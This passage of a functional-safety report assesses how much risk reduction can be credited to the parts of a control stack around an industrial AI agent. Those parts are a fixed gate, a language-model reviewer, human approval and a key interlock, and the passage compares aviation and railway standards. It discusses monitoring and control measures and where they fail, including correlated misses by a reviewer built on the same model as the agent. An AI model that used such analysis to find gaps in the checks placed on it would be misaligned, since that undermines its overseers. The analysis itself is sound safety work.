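**Required SIL.** Without the shutdown system, the two causes have a combined frequency of 0.02 per year. The system has to reduce this to 0.0001 per year, so its pfd can be at most 0.005, which falls in SIL 2.

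**Allocation.** The gate is what HSE calls an interlock, a device that prevents an operator or a control system from taking an action that might start a hazard. As ordinary control software, it can be credited with at most the tenfold risk reduction allowed for the control system, a limit that Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* traces to clause 9.3 of IEC 61511. That is enough here, but with no credit for the gate, the shutdown system would need a pfd of about 0.0009, which is SIL 3.

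As evidence for the gate, the engineers present the requirement, the few lines of logic and the tests at 109, 110 and 111 °C. They also show that the gate runs on a controller the agent cannot alter. The shutdown system needs certified parts, failure data, an annual test and the development measures for SIL 2.

**The reviewer receives no credit.** If it caught nine in ten of the high setpoints, the total would fall from 8 × 10⁻⁵ to 4.4 × 10⁻⁵, but the plant already meets its limit without that reduction. The assessor therefore doesn't need to know the reviewer's miss rate and has to check only that the reviewer cannot block cooling or a heating cut-off.

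The agent is the weak point, because the total stays within the limit only if the agent asks for no more than 1.5 dangerous setpoints a year on average. The plant can't claim that its agent never makes this mistake, since HSE's guidance allows a claim of no better than 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, or about one in 11 years, for a system that isn't safety-related. But the gate records every rejection, so the engineers can see whether the agent averages more than 1.5 a year and suspend it if it does.

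The agent's work orders remain a risk because no rule reliably catches every wording of an order to remove the shutdown system's thermometer. The simplest remedy is to let the agent draft work orders for this reactor but have a person issue them.

### The crew on the line

Suppose that a transfer is due on a line under repair five times a year, and the agent overlooks the crew on one such occasion in ten. It then proposes a dangerous transfer once every two years. Suppose also, to be cautious, that someone is always at the open joint. With the same limit of 10⁻⁴ per year, the plant needs to reduce the risk by a factor of 5,000. A single electronic function that provided all of this reduction would need a pfd of 0.0002, which is SIL 3.

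The gate and the shutdown system contribute nothing, because every number is within limits. The plant has four ways out, and can combine them:

| Way out | pfd | Solvent reaches the crew | Times the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit for the reviewer | 0.1 | Once in 20 years | 500 |
| Permit database that the gate checks | 0.01 | Once in 200 years | 50 |
| Key interlock on the valve | 0.002 | Once in 1,000 years | 10 |
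| Human approval, typical | 0.1 | Once in 20 years | 500 |
| Human approval, best case | 0.01 | Once in 200 years | 50 |
| Operators open the valve, not the agent | Not applicable | Once in 20 years | 500 |
| Key interlock, plus typical approval or no agent authority | Combined | Once in 10,000 years | 1 |

An assessor would probably credit the reviewer with reducing risk by a factor of ten at most, by analogy with the ceiling for the control system. To support the whole claim alone, the reviewer would have to pass about 15,000 representative tests without a miss, and it would still lack the development evidence for SIL 3. Its effectiveness also depends on the shift log. If supervisors fail to record one job in 20, the crew is exposed once in 40 years even with a perfect reviewer, which is 250 times the limit.

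Even with such a small claim, the reviewer would still fall under IEC 61508. The draft scope excludes a system below SIL 1 only if it can meet the tolerable risk on its own, and the reviewer can't.

The case for crediting the reviewer is strongest when a key interlock is already in place and the reviewer only has to reduce the risk by a further factor of ten. The reviewer is needed only when the agent has already overlooked the crew, and those log entries are likely to be harder than most. Missing 10% of them would meet the limit, but a reviewer that misses 10% of all entries about crews might miss 40% of these. The result would then be 4 × 10⁻⁴ per year, four times the limit. Purdue University's teaching slides advise analysts not to credit equipment from a control loop whose failure started the event. An assessor could reasonably extend that advice to a reviewer built on the same model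 as the agent.

CISA and its partners say more bluntly that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control environments. This is guidance rather than a standard, but a plant operator who asked for safety credit for a language model would have to explain why they disagreed with it.

**A new interlock or permit system.** A permit database is cheap, and the gate can check it with one line of logic, but it depends on someone filling it in. The annex that Frederickson reproduces gives 0.01 as a typical failure probability for a trained person who is not under stress, so forgotten permits alone would put the plant at 50 times its limit.

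A key interlock avoids this because the crew cannot start work without using it. The crew turns a switch that cuts off the valve's air supply, which holds the valve shut and releases a key. Only that key opens the guard over the joint, so nobody can reach the gasket while the valve can still move. Protection now depends on a switch, a valve and a key, and engineers can specify all three, find failure data for them and test them every year. The interlock also blocks the same mistake by a human operator. The plant would have to control spare keys strictly.

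**Human approval.** *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* reports that some practitioners take no credit for an operator's response to an alarm, while others claim that it reduces risk by more than a factor of ten. Under HSE's guidance, claiming a probability of failure on demand below 0.1 makes the alarm system and its operator safety-related. They must then meet requirements at SIL 1 or 2, and the plant must state and verify the operator's workload.

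Approving a stream of proposals may be harder to do well than responding to a rare alarm. In Anthropic's test of coding tools, people refused fewer than one in seven dangerous commands. To justify crediting the operator with even 0.1, the plant should require the operator to radio the crew and enter the name of whoever answers. That checks the line itself, whereas an operator who rereads the shift log may misunderstand the same sentence the agent did. According to Purdue's slides, analysts should also credit the operator only once, so the plant can't count the same person's approval and emergency stop as two layers.

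The engineers can remove the agent's permission to move transfer valves and prove by testing that it is gone. The agent then no longer causes the hazard directly, but operators still open valves. If they overlook the crew one time in a hundred, then over the five occasions a year solvent reaches the crew once in 20 years on average, which is no better than with typical human approval. The real rate could be higher if operators just work through a list that the agent wrote.

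The key interlock is the best choice because no other single measure comes as close to the limit, and assessors already accept the kind of evidence it provides. It fits the order of priority that ISO/IEC take from IEC 61508: first inherently safe design, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. Until the interlock is in place, the plant should withdraw the agent's authority over the valve and have a person call the crew before every transfer. Afterwards it can return that authority with human approval.

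The reviewer can stay in the stack as an additional check that gets no credit in the certification. ISO/IEC describe a similar redesign for models that are hard to test: developers separate the risk from the model's influence, which moves the model to usage level C. The reviewer may even be most useful outside the certified functions, because every time it flags a crew that the permit system missed, the safety engineers learn about a line that needs a lock.

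### The same stack on an aircraft

Suppose an agent on an airliner replans the route and sends changes to the flight computer. Fixed rules can check speed and height above the ground, and developers can take these rules up to level A by conventional means. The free text in notices to pilots is the equivalent of the shift log. It might mention, for example, that people are working on the first 300 metres of a runway. A reviewer might connect this remark with the planned landing, which would pass a numeric check.

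The limiting factor is the level C cap in the draft standard from SAE International and EUROCAE. Landing among people and vehicles could be catastrophic, so the protection as a whole needs level A. A small classifier trained on labelled notices could at most work alongside a conventional level A protection, and EASA's draft guidance would exclude a language model from this protection.

The remedy is also the same. If airports published closures as coordinates, a fixed rule could compare them with the planned touchdown point. Asking the pilot to confirm would be weaker. EASA warns in its September 2026 paper that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough, and asks for a workable role with training, alerts and a means of override and recovery.

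### The same stack on a railway

On a railway, the agent might set routes for trains. The interlocking, the signalling logic that blocks conflicting routes, does the job of the gate and the shutdown system, often at SIL 4. The reviewer would read notes about track workers, such as a note that a gang is still at the south crossover.

CENELEC grade machine learning as "not recommended", but a supplier can still use it by justifying the choice in writing. Traceability is harder to get around, because another table in the same annex makes it mandatory at SIL 3 and 4, and CENELEC write that machine learning does not break system requirements down into parts that anyone can trace to the software's architecture and components. The binding requirement at those levels is therefore probably traceability, although that clause doesn't mention AI. At SIL 1 and 2, traceability is only highly recommended,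 so a supplier could justify an alternative.

CENELEC does recommend the reviewer's function from SIL 1 to SIL 4, in the form of a "safety bag", a separate checking computer. A supplier could build one from fixed rules without special justification. To protect the gang at the crossover, the rules would need something to check, such as a clip across the rails that makes the track register as occupied.

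The planned amendment would not help a reviewer in a safety function, because CENELEC intends to draw the amendment's AI examples from areas that are not safety-critical.

### What each regime could accept

In the table, **T** marks the text of a standard in force, **D** a draft standard or official guidance, and **I** an inference from these texts. The SIL 1 entry for a small industrial classifier is an inference from testing, since a few hundred representative logs can support a pfd between 0.1 and 0.01, but not much lower. The supporting specification, TS 22440, is unfinished. Comments on the committee draft of its third part, which contains worked examples, closed only in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's project record.

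| Regime | Role of the learned reviewer | Highest level conceivable today | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial | Extra block, with no risk reduction claimed | No SIL and no credit (I) | Evidence that its blocks do no harm (I) |
| Industrial | Narrow check within the control system | Factor of 10 and no SIL: the ceiling is T, its use for a reviewer is I | Independence from the agent, and tests on entries the agent misread (I) |
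| Industrial | Small classifier in a safety function | SIL 1 (I), if it counts as class II (D) | The third edition of IEC 61508 and TS 22440 (D) |
| Industrial | General language model in a safety function | None, if it counts as class III (I) | Any known set of suitable methods (D) |
| Aviation | Classifier trained by supervised learning | DAL C (D) | A published ED-324, and agreed methods for levels A and B (D) |
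| Aviation | Language model | DAL D, with slight effects only (D) | Final EASA guidance, and a standard that covers reinforcement learning (D) |
| Railway | Any learned reviewer below SIL 1 | Basic Integrity (T) | No special justification needed (T) |
| Railway | Part of a SIL 1 or 2 function | SIL 2, if the assessor accepts a written justification (I) | Generally recognised good practice for verification (T) |
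| Railway | Part of a SIL 3 or 4 function | None (I), because traceability is mandatory (T) | A way to trace requirements into a trained model (I) |
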